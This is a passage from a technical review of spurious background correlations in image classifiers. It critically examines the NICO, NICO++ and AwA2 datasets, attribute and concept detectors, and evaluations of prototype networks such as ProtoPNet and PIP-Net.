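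- Compositional bias leaves some of the test contexts out of the training set.
- Adversarial bias does the same and also controls the other classes. In training, the other classes appear in contexts where the target class never does. In the test, the target class appears in those contexts.

A split creates a spurious correlation only if it associates a context with a class, and whether it does is not always clear from its name. The table shows six possible splits, each with 100 dogs and 100 cats in training. Its last column gives the share of dogs among the training photographs taken on grass.

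| Split | Dogs in training | Cats in training | Test | Dogs among grass photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 50 grass, 50 snow | 50 grass, 50 snow | Both classes half on grass, half on snow | 50% |
| Proportional, same dominant context | 80 grass, 20 snow | 80 grass, 20 snow | Both classes half on grass, half on snow | 50% |
| Proportional, different dominant contexts | 80 grass, 20 snow | 20 grass, 80 snow | Both classes half on grass, half on snow | 80% |
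| Compositional, same context held back | 50 grass, 50 snow | 50 grass, 50 snow | Both classes in the street | 50% |
| Compositional, snow held back for dogs only | 100 grass | 50 grass, 50 snow | Both classes half on grass, half on snow | 67% |
| Adversarial | 100 grass | 100 snow | Dogs on snow, cats on grass | 100% |

When the share is 50%, grass does not help distinguish dogs from cats, so training does not reward using a grass prototype for "dog". The network may still do badly on street images because it has never seen any. When the share is higher, grass predicts "dog" and training rewards such a prototype. The adversarial test is the hardest because every background in it predicts the wrong animal.

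In their own experiments with proportional bias, He and colleagues chose each class's dominant context at random, so some classes would have had a dominant context to themselves, while others might have shared one. The results mix the effect of spurious correlations with the effect of seeing some contexts rarely.

A random split of NICO also links some classes to contexts, because the classes do not all have the same contexts. Only three animals have an "on beach" context: dogs with 280 photographs, horses with 165 and monkeys with 50. Dogs make up 57% of the "on beach" animal photographs but only 13% of all the animal photographs. Under minimum bias the test images have the same correlation between dogs and beaches, so the test would not reveal a prototype for "dog" that relies on the beach.

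Wang and colleagues built a harder split that combines several kinds of bias. They gave each of the ten animals a dominant training context that was as distinctive as possible, such as grass for dogs, snow for cats and rivers for cows. They made six other contexts progressively rarer, using only 2% of the available images for the rarest, and held back three more for the test. A standard network, ResNet-18, classified 42.6% of the test images correctly. Scarce images and unfamiliar contexts would also have lowered that score, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the spurious correlations. Schlinge and colleagues later tested prototype networks on a split of NICO based on colour.

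### The Non-I.I.D. Index

To measure how much the training and test images of a class differ, He and colleagues defined the Non-I.I.D. Index. A trained network turns each image into a vector of features $g(x)$. For a class $C$, the index is

$$NI(C)=\left\lVert\frac{\overline{g(X^C_{\text{train}})}-\overline{g(X^C_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma\!\left(g(X^C)\right)}\right\rVert_2$$

The bars denote averages over the class's images, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each feature over the training and test images together. The index compares the average training and test images feature by feature and combines the differences into a single distance. If there were only two features, and their averages differed by 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, the index would be $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$.

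He and colleagues first calculated the index on ImageNet. They picked ten common animals, drew one subclass of each at random (a Labrador for "dog", for example), and trained a network to tell them apart. They did this three times with different subclasses. Classes with a higher index had a higher test error, with a correlation of 0.95.

The correlation between the index and the test error could arise even if the training and test sets contained the same mix of scenes. The network that supplied the features had learned from the training images, and if it partly memorised them, it may represent them differently from new ones, which would raise both the index and the test error. Two random samples from the same source almost never have exactly the same average, so the positive index for every class is weak evidence for He and colleagues' conclusion that ImageNet's training and test images differ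 in distribution. The index also does not distinguish a change of background from a change of pose, lighting or breed.

The index is more useful for comparing splits of the same collection. With a random split of NICO, it averaged 3.85 for animals and 3.20 for vehicles. It rose as the difference between the dominant contexts in training and testing grew, and fell as the training data included more of the test contexts.

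Accuracy mostly moved in the opposite direction. In one experiment with animals, each class had a dominant training context with five times as many images as the average of its other contexts. Accuracy was 43.23% when that context had four times as many test images as the others, and 37.17% when it had one-fifth as many.

For vehicles, He and colleagues combined two kinds of bias. They trained on seven contexts of each class and tested on the other three. They also increased one training context from the same size as the others to five times their size, which raised its share of the class's training images from 14% to 45%.

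| Size of dominant context relative to the others | Accuracy in unseen contexts |
|---|---|
| Equal | 37.07% |
| 2 times | 35.20% |
| 3 times | 34.53% |
| 4 times | 34.13% |
| 5 times | 33.73% |

The test contexts stayed unfamiliar throughout, so their novelty alone cannot explain the drop of 3.34 percentage points. The network may have associated the dominant context with the class, or it may have learned the vehicle itself less well because it saw less variety in the remaining contexts. He and colleagues also tried a training method that reweights the images in each batch to weaken the links between features. It reached 35.02% at the most extreme setting, 1.29 points better than the ordinary network.

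All these accuracies come from a small network that He and colleagues trained from scratch in 2019 on images of 64 by 64 pixels. Prototype networks usually start from a pretrained backbone and use larger images, so their accuracy on NICO could be much higher, and a change of context could affect them differently.

### NICO++

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) built a much larger successor, *NICO++*, with a set of contexts shared by all classes. It contains 232,400 images of 80 classes: 40 of animals, 12 of plants, 14 of vehicles and 14 of other objects and substances. They downloaded more than a million search results and kept an image only when two annotators agreed on it.

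All classes share ten contexts, including grass, water, rock, autumn, winter and dim light. Each covers several related scenes. "Water", for example, includes swimming, pools and rivers. Each class also has ten contexts of its own, which may be actions, colours, camera angles or accompanying objects. The shared contexts solve the beach problem in NICO, because a researcher can choose contexts in which every class appears. But some of them change the whole picture, not just the background. Dim light, for example, falls on a fox as well as on the forest behind it.

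Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training and test data can differ. Covariate shift is a change in the images, such as from cows on grass in training to cows on a beach in testing. Concept shift is a change in the rule for labelling images, as would happen if bison were labelled as cows in the training set but not in the test set.

To measure covariate shift, they consider pairs of classifiers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Let $L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2)$ be how much the two disagree on average over the training images, and $L_{\text{te}}(h_1,h_2)$ the same for the test images. The measure is the largest gap that any pair can produce:

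$$M_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{h_1,h_2}\left|L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2)-L_{\text{te}}(h_1,h_2)\right|$$

If two classifiers agree on almost every training image but often disagree on test images, the test images must differ in kind from the training images. Concept shift is the difference between the correct labelling rule for the training data, $f_{\text{tr}}$, and the correct rule for the test data, $f_{\text{te}}$. Zhang and colleagues calculate how much the two rules disagree on the training images and on the test images, and report the smaller value as $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$ and the larger as $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}$.

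For loss functions that are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, these quantities limit the test error $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$ of a classifier with training error $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$:

$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}-M_{\text{cov}}-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{te}}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}+M_{\text{cov}}+M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$$

The table compares NICO++ with two older collections, PACS and DomainNet, which mix photographs with drawings and other styles.

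| Collection | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller value | Concept shift, larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |

Taken at face value, the PACS figures mean that even a classifier with no training error would have a test error of at least 0.537 − 0.325, or about 21%. For NICO++ the lower bound is negative, so it does not rule out a perfect classifier. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NICO++ is a fairer test of generalisation, because its images change a lot between contexts while the labelling rule stays almost the same.

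The estimates of concept shift do not quite measure concept shift as defined. Nobody can write down the correct labelling rule, so Zhang and colleagues approximated it with networks trained on the training contexts and on the test contexts. The high values for PACS probably reflect networks failing on unfamiliar styles more than any real change in the labels, since a sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog". Similarly, a network that relied on grass to recognise cows and failed on beaches would raise the estimate, even though the correct label is the same in both places.

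A spurious correlation does not require concept shift. In the dogs-and-cats split with different dominant contexts, every photograph keeps its correct label, but the share of dogs among photographs on grass falls from 80% in training to 50% in the test. NICO++ can therefore have low concept shift and still produce strong spurious correlations, depending on how a researcher splits the images.

Zhang and colleagues tried two splits, both of which give each class two dominant contexts and twelve minor ones in training. In the "random" split, a context that dominates one class's training images can appear in the test with another class, so relying on it can lead to errors. In the "compositional" split, the dominant contexts never appear in the test. A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 74.19% on the random split and 78.01% on the compositional one.

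Spurious correlation may not explain the whole 3.8-point difference. A network trained on images from the test contexts also did worse on the random split, by 1.6 points (84.60% against 86.18%), so the random test was probably harder anyway. The compositional split guarantees only that a spurious correlation between dominant contexts and labels cannot lower test accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues write that the split has no such correlation. If two classes have different dominant contexts in training, a network can still learn to tell them apart by background, and a prototype could show that background to the user.

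Pretraining has a much larger effect than the choice of split. In another benchmark with six shared contexts for training and four for testing, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights reached 54.0%. The same network reached 77.5% in the main experiments, presumably with pretrained weights.

### Cows on grass and birds on water

Several research groups have used NICO++ to build training sets with a known spurious correlation. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, built one from photographs of cows and birds. In 90% of the training images, cows appeared on grass and birds on water. The test images reversed this pairing. A ResNet-18 classified 97.2% of the training images correctly but only 59.9% of the test images.

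Murali and colleagues also trained the network on balanced data, with equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on water, birds on grass and birds on water. It then scored 80.2% on cows on water and birds on grass, about 20 percentage points higher than the original network. This is good evidence that the original network had relied on the background. The network trained on balanced data still got about 20% of the images wrong, so the correlation between animal and background doesn't explain all of the original network's mistakes. The original network must also have used the animals to some extent, because a classifier that looked only at grass and water would have scored well below 50% on this test.

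The same researchers built a dataset that pairs dogs with outdoor scenes and lizards with rock, again with a 90% correlation between animal and background. Accuracy was 87.2% in training and 63.9% on a test set with the correlation reversed.

Murali and colleagues argue that a network uses a spurious feature, such as a background that predicts the class, when that feature is easier to learn than the real one. They tested this with pictures made of two halves, either of which was enough to determine the class. The lower half showed a coat or a dress. In one version, the upper half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to recognise than the clothing, and the network's accuracy fell to about 51% when that half was blanked out. In another, the upper half showed an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise, and accuracy stayed at 99%. Grass and water have simple colours and textures,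 which may explain why the network for cows and birds learned them readily.

A context that appears with only one class can sometimes mislead a network, even if that context is very rare in the training set. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used a version of NICO++ with 60 classes and six contexts. They removed one context, such as autumn, from the training set and then put back a few images of a single class in that context, such as aeroplanes in autumn. They tested the network on other classes in autumn and counted how many it mistook for aeroplanes. In five of nine trials with different classes and contexts, putting back ten images, less than 0.02% of the training set, was enough to change the number of these mistakes significantly.

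### Foxes and wolves in autumn and dim light

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) trained networks on a newer NICO subset to distinguish foxes from wolves in four contexts, which they call spurious. Both animals appear in all four contexts, so the correlation between animal and context is weaker than that description suggests.

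| Training context | Foxes | Wolves | Share of foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 401 | 239 | 63% |
| Outdoor | 161 | 325 | 33% |
| Rock | 152 | 265 | 36% |
| Water | 186 | 277 | 40% |

In the set of foxes and wolves, guessing "fox" for training photographs with grass as the context and "wolf" for all others would be right 63% of the time. Always guessing "wolf" would be right 55% of the time, so the context adds only 8 percentage points. In the set of cows and birds, guessing from the context alone would be right for 90% of the training photographs.

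The test set contains 649 photographs of foxes and wolves in autumn and in dim light, two contexts absent from training. The design therefore mainly holds contexts back, like the split in the earlier table that tests both dogs and cats in the street, and does not reverse the correlation.

With standard training, a pretrained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 90.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and context, and the four combinations here are foxes or wolves in autumn or dim light. The 16-point gap shows that the network did much worse on at least one group than on the others. It may have associated some backgrounds with wolves, but dim light also hides the colour of a fox's coat, which could produce a similar gap even if the network ignored the background.

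Yadav and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy to 87.4% with a method that cuts out each animal, generates new backgrounds for it, and trains the network to produce similar features for the same animal on different backgrounds. The improvement fits the view that the original network relied on the background, but the generated pictures also enlarged the training set from 2,006 images to 8,326, and the method changed training to favour the groups with the highest loss. Either change could have raised accuracy even if the original network had not relied on the background.

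## The AwA2 dataset and attributes that occur together

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) lists 85 attributes, such as "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce", for each of 50 kinds of animal. Unlike NICO, it has no labels for the context of each photograph, so a researcher cannot use its labels to train a model on zebras in one setting and test it on zebras in another.

*Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AwA2 to replace an older collection whose photographs were not publicly available. AwA2 keeps the same 50 classes and 85 attributes, with 37,322 freely licensed photographs from sources such as Flickr and Wikipedia. Most classes are species, but a few, such as dalmatians, are breeds. The classes range from 100 photographs of moles to 1,645 of horses.

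Researchers use both collections for zero-shot learning, which means recognising classes for which a model has had no training images. The model learns to detect attributes in photographs of 40 species, then recognises the other ten from their lists of attributes. A model that has never seen a leopard, for example, might have learned to detect spots from dalmatians. Direct Attribute Prediction, an early method, chooses the species $c$ whose list best fits the photograph $x$:

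$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\prod_{m=1}^{85}\frac{p(a_m^c\mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

Here $a_m^c$ is the value of attribute $m$ for species $c$, and the denominator corrects for how common that value is among the training species. Because the method multiplies 85 terms, one badly wrong detector output can rule out the right species. If the "flippers" detector responds to water instead of flippers, the method may classify a swimming hippopotamus as a seal.

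### One list of attributes per species

All of AwA2's attributes are class-level, which means that annotators record each attribute once for a whole class and apply it to every image in that class, whether or not it is visible. This saves a great deal of work, since 4,250 entries (85 attributes for each of 50 classes) supply about 3.2 million image labels. But every photograph of a zebra then has the label "stripes", even if tall grass hides everything except the ears.

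*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) note that all images of an AwA2 class share the same labels. A model that recognises the species can therefore get all 85 labels right without detecting any of the attributes. Suppose a collection contains only zebras on savannah, seals on ice and cows in meadows. A "stripes" detector that responds to savannah would label every photograph correctly and score the same as one that responds to stripes. In AwA2, savannah alone would not be enough to predict stripes, because antelopes live there too, but savannah combined with the outline of a horse might be.

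How well this shortcut works depends on how researchers split the photographs. Both papers use a split with 22,393 training photographs and 7,465 test photographs of the same 50 species, so recognising the species is enough for a perfect score. In the zero-shot split, the test species don't appear in training, so a "stripes" detector that had learned to detect savannah from zebra photographs would probably miss a tiger in a forest. It would still succeed on a new striped animal on the savannah.

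In tests by Schlinge and colleagues, ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net reached F1 scores of 92–94% on AwA2. Neither split records where an attribute is in the picture, so these scores give no information about where the prototypes match.

### Flippers, bare skin and the ocean

Some researchers use a reduced version of AwA2 with only nine attributes: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. The first six describe the animal's appearance, and "plains" describes its habitat. An object mask can help to judge a prototype for "flippers", but "fierce" and "solitary" have no correct region in a photograph.

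Even when an attribute has a clear location, a prototype can be correct on the background or wrong on the animal. The table uses a photograph of a seal in the sea as an example.

| Attribute | What its prototype matches | On the background? | Right evidence for the attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flippers | A flipper | No | Yes |
| Flippers | Hairless skin | No | No |
| Flippers | The sea | Yes | No |
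| Ocean | The sea | Yes | Yes |
| Ocean | A flipper | No | No |

Background overlap would detect the mistake only in the third row. It would miss the prototype that matches hairless skin, because the skin is part of the seal. That prototype will fail on an animal with hairless skin but no flippers, such as a hippopotamus. For "ocean", background overlap would penalise the correct prototype but not the one that matches a flipper.

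The answer changes if the network uses the sea prototype to recognise the species, because a seal on a beach is still a seal. The seal also keeps its "ocean" label on the beach, because the label is assigned to the species. To predict that label there, a detector has to use something other than the sea, most likely the seal itself. Class-level labels can therefore lead a habitat detector to rely less on the background.

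### Detecting an attribute without its usual companion

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, measured how much attribute detectors depend on other attributes that usually accompany the one they should detect. They began with a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it to predict attributes from photographs of 40 species. For an attribute $b$ and a possible companion $z$, they compared the network's predictions on images that have both attributes with its predictions on images that have only $b$:

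$$\text{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{average predicted probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average predicted probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

If the network gives "spots" an average probability of 0.8 for spotted animals with long legs and 0.2 for other spotted animals, the bias is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For each attribute, Singh and colleagues considered the other attributes that occur with it reasonably often and chose the one with the highest bias. They kept the 20 most biased pairs, which ranged from 3.67 for "white" with "ground" to 320 for "blue" with "coastal".

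They then tested each of the 20 attributes on two sets of photographs of the ten remaining species. One set contained the images with the attribute but not its companion, and the other contained the images with both. Both sets also included all the images without the attribute. The score was average precision, which is 100% when the network ranks every image with the attribute above every image without it.

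Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch because the original code was not available. Using their own network, they found 18 of the original 20 most biased attributes. Several companion attributes often tied for the highest bias, and the researchers attributed these ties to the class-level labels. They used the original pairs for the scores below.

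| Training method | Without companion, original | Without companion, reproduction | With companion, original | With companion, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.4% | 19.5% | 72.2% | 69.0% |
| Feature splitting | 20.8% | 19.2% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| Removing images that have both | 22.7% | 21.7% | 58.3% | 65.2% |

Singh and colleagues proposed feature splitting, which divides the 2,048 features that feed the final layer into two halves. When a training image has an attribute without its companion, the method replaces the second half with a recent average, so the network has to learn the attribute from the first half. The loss also gives these images more weight. The original experiment showed a small improvement on AwA2, but Kim and colleagues found a small decline. Their version improved on standard training only when they gave the first part 1,792 of the features, and then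 by just 0.2 points on images that have the attribute without its companion.

The standard network's score fell from about 70% with the companion attribute to 19.5% without it, which is hardly better than chance. A random ranking would score roughly the share of images that have the attribute. According to the image counts in the reproduction, that share averages about 31% with the companion and 18% without it. (These averages leave out "bush", because its counts add up to more than the whole test set.) For "blue", a random ranking would score about 12% in both sets, but the reproduced network scored 94.8% on blue animals with the "coastal" attribute and 8.2% on those without it.

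These are the worst cases, however, and the procedure was bound to find some. Following the original description, Kim and colleagues measured bias on the same ten species that supplied the scores. The method therefore selects attributes that the network misses when a companion attribute is absent, then reports those same misses as its result. With 85 attributes and only ten species, some pairs would probably show a large gap by chance.

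The comparison also never shows the same species with and without the companion, because each label applies to a whole species. The group without the companion contains 310 images for each of "hunter", "plains" and "meat", which suggests that the same single species makes up all three groups. A network might fail to detect "blue" in a new species because that animal's colour looks different, even if the network had never used the coast as a cue.

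Only two of the 20 companion attributes, "ground" and "coastal", clearly name an animal's surroundings, while others include "strong", "smelly" and "big". In five pairs, the attribute that the network should detect is a habitat, such as "jungle" with the companion "muscle" or "mountains" with the companion "paws". The network may have predicted these habitats from the animal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that detectors learn combinations of attributes, but only weak evidence that they use the background.

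Singh and colleagues had another method, which trained the network to use different regions for an object and something that often appears with it, such as a skateboard and the person riding it. They did not apply it to attributes, because attributes often have no clear boundaries in the image.

### The Attribute Prototype Network

Xu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, tried to locate attributes without location labels. Their network learns one prototype for each of AwA2's 85 attributes, such as "stripes" and "flippers". In ProtoPNet, by contrast, a person has to look at a prototype's image patches and guess what it represents.

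For attribute $k$, the network multiplies the prototype $p_k$ with the backbone's feature vector $f_{i,j}(x)$ in each grid cell and keeps the largest result as its prediction:

$$\hat a_k=\max_{i,j}\,\langle p_k,f_{i,j}(x)\rangle$$

A regression loss makes these predictions match the species' list of attributes. On its own, this loss has the weakness of all class-level labels, because the "stripes" prototype can match anything that zebras and tigers have in common. Xu and colleagues therefore added a loss that discourages unrelated attributes from using the same features. They used AwA2's nine groups of attributes, which Xu, Xian and colleagues (2022), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Any-Shot Learning*, list as colour, texture, shape, body parts, behaviour, nutrition, activity, habitat and character. The decorrelation loss is

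$$L_{AD}=\sum_{c}\sum_{l}\lVert P_c^{S_l}\rVert_2$$

where $P_c^{S_l}$ contains the values at position $c$ of all the prototypes in group $l$. Suppose two prototypes have the values 3 and 4 at the same position. If they belong to the same group, they add $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ to the loss. If they belong to different groups, they add 3 + 4 = 7. Sharing a feature is therefore cheaper within a group than between groups, which gives "stripes" a reason not to use the same features as "plains". The loss contains no information about where the animal is, though, so a "stripes" prototype could still use a background feature that no other group needs.

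A final loss keeps each prototype's matches close together in the image. The table shows the effect of adding each component in turn. Accuracy is measured on species absent from training, and the last column gives the share of bird parts the network located correctly.

| Network | AwA2 accuracy | Bird accuracy | Bird parts located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 64.9% | 70.0% | 30.7% |
| With attribute prototypes | 66.3% | 71.5% | 35.2% |
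| With decorrelation loss | 67.7% | 71.8% | 49.0% |
| With compactness loss | 68.4% | 72.0% | 52.8% |

The decorrelation loss raised accuracy on AwA2 by 1.4 percentage points. On birds, it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, but the share of correctly located parts rose by 13.8 points. Accuracy therefore seems to be a poor measure of whether a prototype matches the right region. AwA2 has no labels for part locations, so Xu and colleagues could not measure whether the loss had a similar effect there.

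Xu and colleagues could only inspect the maps. In the 2022 paper's examples, the "stripes" prototype matches the black and white stripes of a zebra and the yellow and black stripes of a tiger, but in a photograph of a caged rat it matches the bars of the cage. They blame the class-level labels for this error. The prototype seems to have learned what stripes look like but found them on the wrong object. A prototype that had learned savannah could also overlap heavily with the background, so a high overlap could not distinguish the two.

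The 2022 paper also tested the maps on people, using AwA2 and SUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. Participants compared the network's maps with maps produced for the base network by two standard visualisation methods, CAM and Grad-CAM. They judged the new maps more accurate in 76.0% of comparisons with CAM and 74.4% of those with Grad-CAM. In another test, participants saw three maps for one attribute and chose between two possible names for it. They were right 89.0% of the time with the new maps, 55.0% with CAM and 60.0% with Grad-CAM, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

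These results show that the maps make sense to people, but not which pixels the network used. The maps come from upsampling, which has the same faults here as in ProtoPNet. The attribute prototypes also do not produce the class score. In the 2020 version, the network averages its features over the whole image and compares the result with each species' list of attributes, so the prototypes influence the class only by changing how the backbone learns. The 2022 version also uses the prototypes' maps to crop the image and classifies both the crop and the full photograph, which raised accuracy on AwA2 from 68.4% to 69.9%.

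### Detectors that respond to the wrong region

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors use the wrong region only because doing so helps on the training data. It used concept bottleneck models, which predict named features before the class. The study did not include AwA2, but its results are relevant to any detector that learns from attribute labels.

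Raman and colleagues made simple images in which each position contains a triangle or a square. The network had to identify the shape at each position. The shapes varied independently, so the one on the left gave no information about the one on the right. They used three tests:

- Locality leakage is the largest change in a prediction that an algorithm can cause by altering only pixels outside the relevant region.
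- Locality intervention compares real images in which the feature has the same true value but other features differ, and takes the largest difference in the prediction.
- Locality masking covers either the relevant region or the region of an unrelated feature, and compares the effects on the prediction.

All the networks identified the shapes perfectly, but leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it exceeded 0.9 in seven-layer networks. There, altering the rest of the image could almost completely reverse the prediction for a shape. Leakage still reached 1.0 in seven-layer networks when Raman and colleagues held the number of parameters or the size of the receptive field constant, so they concluded that depth was the main cause.

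Leakage, like the spatial misalignment benchmark for prototypes, measures the worst possible change. The masking test found less dependence on irrelevant pixels in the same seven-layer network. Covering the relevant shape changed its prediction by 0.500 on average, while covering an unrelated shape changed it by only 0.052. The network was mostly using the right shape, although an algorithm could exploit its sensitivity to other pixels. Two newer designs had lower leakage but did much worse on masking. In concept embedding models, which represent each feature with a vector, the changes were 0.380 for the relevant shape and 0.355 for an unrelated one. In probabilistic concept bottleneck models, which also estimate uncertainty, they were 0.384 and 0.329. These two designs are stronger evidence that a detector can depend on the wrong region even when the data contain no shortcut, though covering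 a shape also produces an image unlike any in training.

On real photographs, the ordinary concept bottleneck model's predictions also depended on unrelated regions. For birds, covering the relevant body part changed the prediction by 0.113, and covering an unrelated part of the bird, rather than the background, changed it by 0.107. The network could still predict a tail's colour when the tail was covered, apparently from the head and body. For objects in MSCOCO, the corresponding changes were 0.144 and 0.095. Unlike the shapes, the birds offer a shortcut, because their attribute labels are also assigned by species.

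The intervention test suggests that more varied training data would help. When training included half of the available combinations of features, the largest difference fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for birds and MSCOCO. AwA2 has little of this variety, because its 85 attributes occur in at most 50 combinations, one for each species, and only 40 in zero-shot training.

Labelling each image separately would add attribute combinations, since a zebra with hidden stripes would no longer count as striped. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares class-level and image-level labels on birds. It measures whether a detector responds closer to its own body part than to other parts, with 0.5 as the chance level. Detectors scored 0.519 when trained on class-level labels and 0.569 when trained on image-level labels, so image-level labels helped only a little.

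Training on feature locations has a much larger effect. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* tests a model that learns from marked regions as well as labels. For features that cover less than 1% of the image, the model found the right place 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8–52.1% for three models without this training. Removing the training on regions, with the architecture unchanged, sharply reduced its localisation score. In the same comparison, *SL-CBM* (2026) located features less well than every model trained on feature labels in five of six datasets. SL-CBM is designed to produce maps that preserve the evidence for a feature when everything else is hidden.

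AwA2 would need new annotations before anyone could train or test a model this way. *ASCENT-ViT* (2025) used Segment Anything 2, a model that outlines objects in images, to add such annotations for ten of the 85 attributes.

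## ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net tested on NICO and AwA2

Schlinge and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on NICO, AwA2 and two standard datasets for prototype networks, CUB (200 bird species) and Cars196 (196 car models). They chose NICO to test whether the networks learn prototypes of the object when the background differs between training and testing. They reported accuracy on all four datasets, but used only CUB to measure how much the prototypes overlap the background.

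### The networks and the 22 metrics

All the networks used a pretrained ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid. On NICO, ProtoPNet had 50 prototypes, five for each of ten animals, and ProtoPool had a pool of 50. On AwA2, ProtoPNet had 490 prototypes, ten for each of 49 attributes, and ProtoPool had 168. PIP-Net starts with one prototype for each of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels and stops using most of them during training. It ended up with 214 on NICO and 206 on AwA2.

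The researchers set aside a test set from each collection and divided the other images into four parts. They trained each network four times, each time holding out a different part for validation, to choose the best version of the network. The published scores are averages over the four runs.

Schlinge and colleagues also released their code as an open-source library, QuanProto. It computes 22 metrics, 13 of them new, in five families:

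- Output-completeness metrics add faint noise outside the region that a saliency map highlights, and record how much the map and the prototype's score change.
- Continuity metrics slightly alter the colours, sharpness and noise of the whole image, and record how much the prototypes and the prediction change.
- Contrastivity metrics compare prototypes with one another, both in where they match and in what features they represent.
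- Covariate complexity metrics, which include background overlap, compare saliency maps with object masks and labelled body parts.
- Compactness metrics count the prototypes in use and the non-zero weights in the final layer.

The metrics for individual prototypes mostly cover only the five that respond most strongly to each test image, because a user would see only a few. They therefore miss any background prototype that ranks lower.

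### Splitting NICO by colour

Schlinge and colleagues used NICO's 12,980 animal photographs but not its context labels, because they judged that too few contexts were distinct environments. Many contexts describe the animal itself, but enough name a place that Wang, Zhou and colleagues were able to build their harder split from the labels.

Schlinge and colleagues instead separated the training and test images with a simple colour analysis in the HSV colour space, which describes each colour by its hue, saturation and brightness. The paper refers readers to the implementation for details and does not specify which colours went into which set, or whether they split each class separately.

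The result is hard to interpret without those details. For example, if the training set contained the greener photographs of every animal and the test set the rest, green would hardly help to tell cows from dogs, and the test would mainly measure how well the networks classify photographs with unfamiliar colours.

If the training set instead showed cows on green backgrounds and dogs on white ones, and the test set swapped the backgrounds, high accuracy would be much stronger evidence against reliance on the background. The paper describes the split as having "varying distributions across training and test data", which could describe either split.

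Without object masks, the analysis presumably covered the whole image, including the animal. Dividing the images by colour could then put white bears in one set and brown bears in the other, so the sets would differ in the animal as well as the background.

### Accuracy on NICO

The table gives the test scores for both collections, with the standard deviation over the four runs after the ± sign. The pruned version of ProtoPNet is the same network after the step meant to delete background prototypes.

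| Network | NICO accuracy | AwA2 accuracy | AwA2 F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 90.04 ± 1.30% | 43.86 ± 3.01% | 91.74 ± 0.60% |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 90.19 ± 1.15% | 40.61 ± 8.45% | 91.75 ± 0.47% |
| ProtoPool | 89.89 ± 0.92% | 46.33 ± 6.45% | 91.98 ± 1.29% |
| PIP-Net | 91.40 ± 0.00% | 62.41 ± 0.00% | 94.47 ± 0.00% |

PIP-Net's standard deviations are probably wrong. Four networks trained on different sets of photographs would be unlikely to produce results that match to two decimal places, or to all end up with exactly 214 prototypes. PIP-Net's results do vary in the contrastivity and continuity tests, so the figures here may come from a single run.

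On NICO, the best and worst networks score only 1.5 percentage points apart, and ProtoPNet's and ProtoPool's scores vary by about a point between runs. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer one design over another.

Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the colour shift caused no significant loss of performance and that prototype networks are generally robust to such shifts. But they don't report accuracy without the shift, so readers can't calculate the loss from the paper. The shift lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy by one point if it would have scored 91% on familiar colours, or by eight points, with five times as many errors, if it would have scored 98%.

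The paper does not report accuracy on the validation images, which would have been a reasonable baseline. The colour split separated the test images from the training and validation images, so the validation images should have had the same range of colours as the training images. The baseline would have been slightly too high because the researchers used the validation images to choose the best version of each network.

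The other datasets cannot serve as a baseline. ProtoPNet scored 70.18% on the birds, but telling apart 200 bird species is much harder than telling apart ten kinds of animal, and Schlinge and colleagues describe NICO as the easiest of their four tasks. They also did not test an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on the same split, so the results cannot show whether prototypes make a network more or less robust.

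### Accuracy and F1 on AwA2

For AwA2, the networks predicted an animal's attributes instead of its species. Schlinge and colleagues used the 49 of 85 attributes they considered visible.

The paper does not list the 49 attributes, but they probably include habitats. AwA2 has 33 attributes for colour, coat, build and body parts, and two for stance ("bipedal" and "quadrupedal"). It also has exactly 14 for surroundings, such as "ocean", "forest" and "cave", which would bring the total to 49. The match could be a coincidence, because the other 14 could instead include visible activities such as "swims". If habitats are included, some prototypes *should* match the background.

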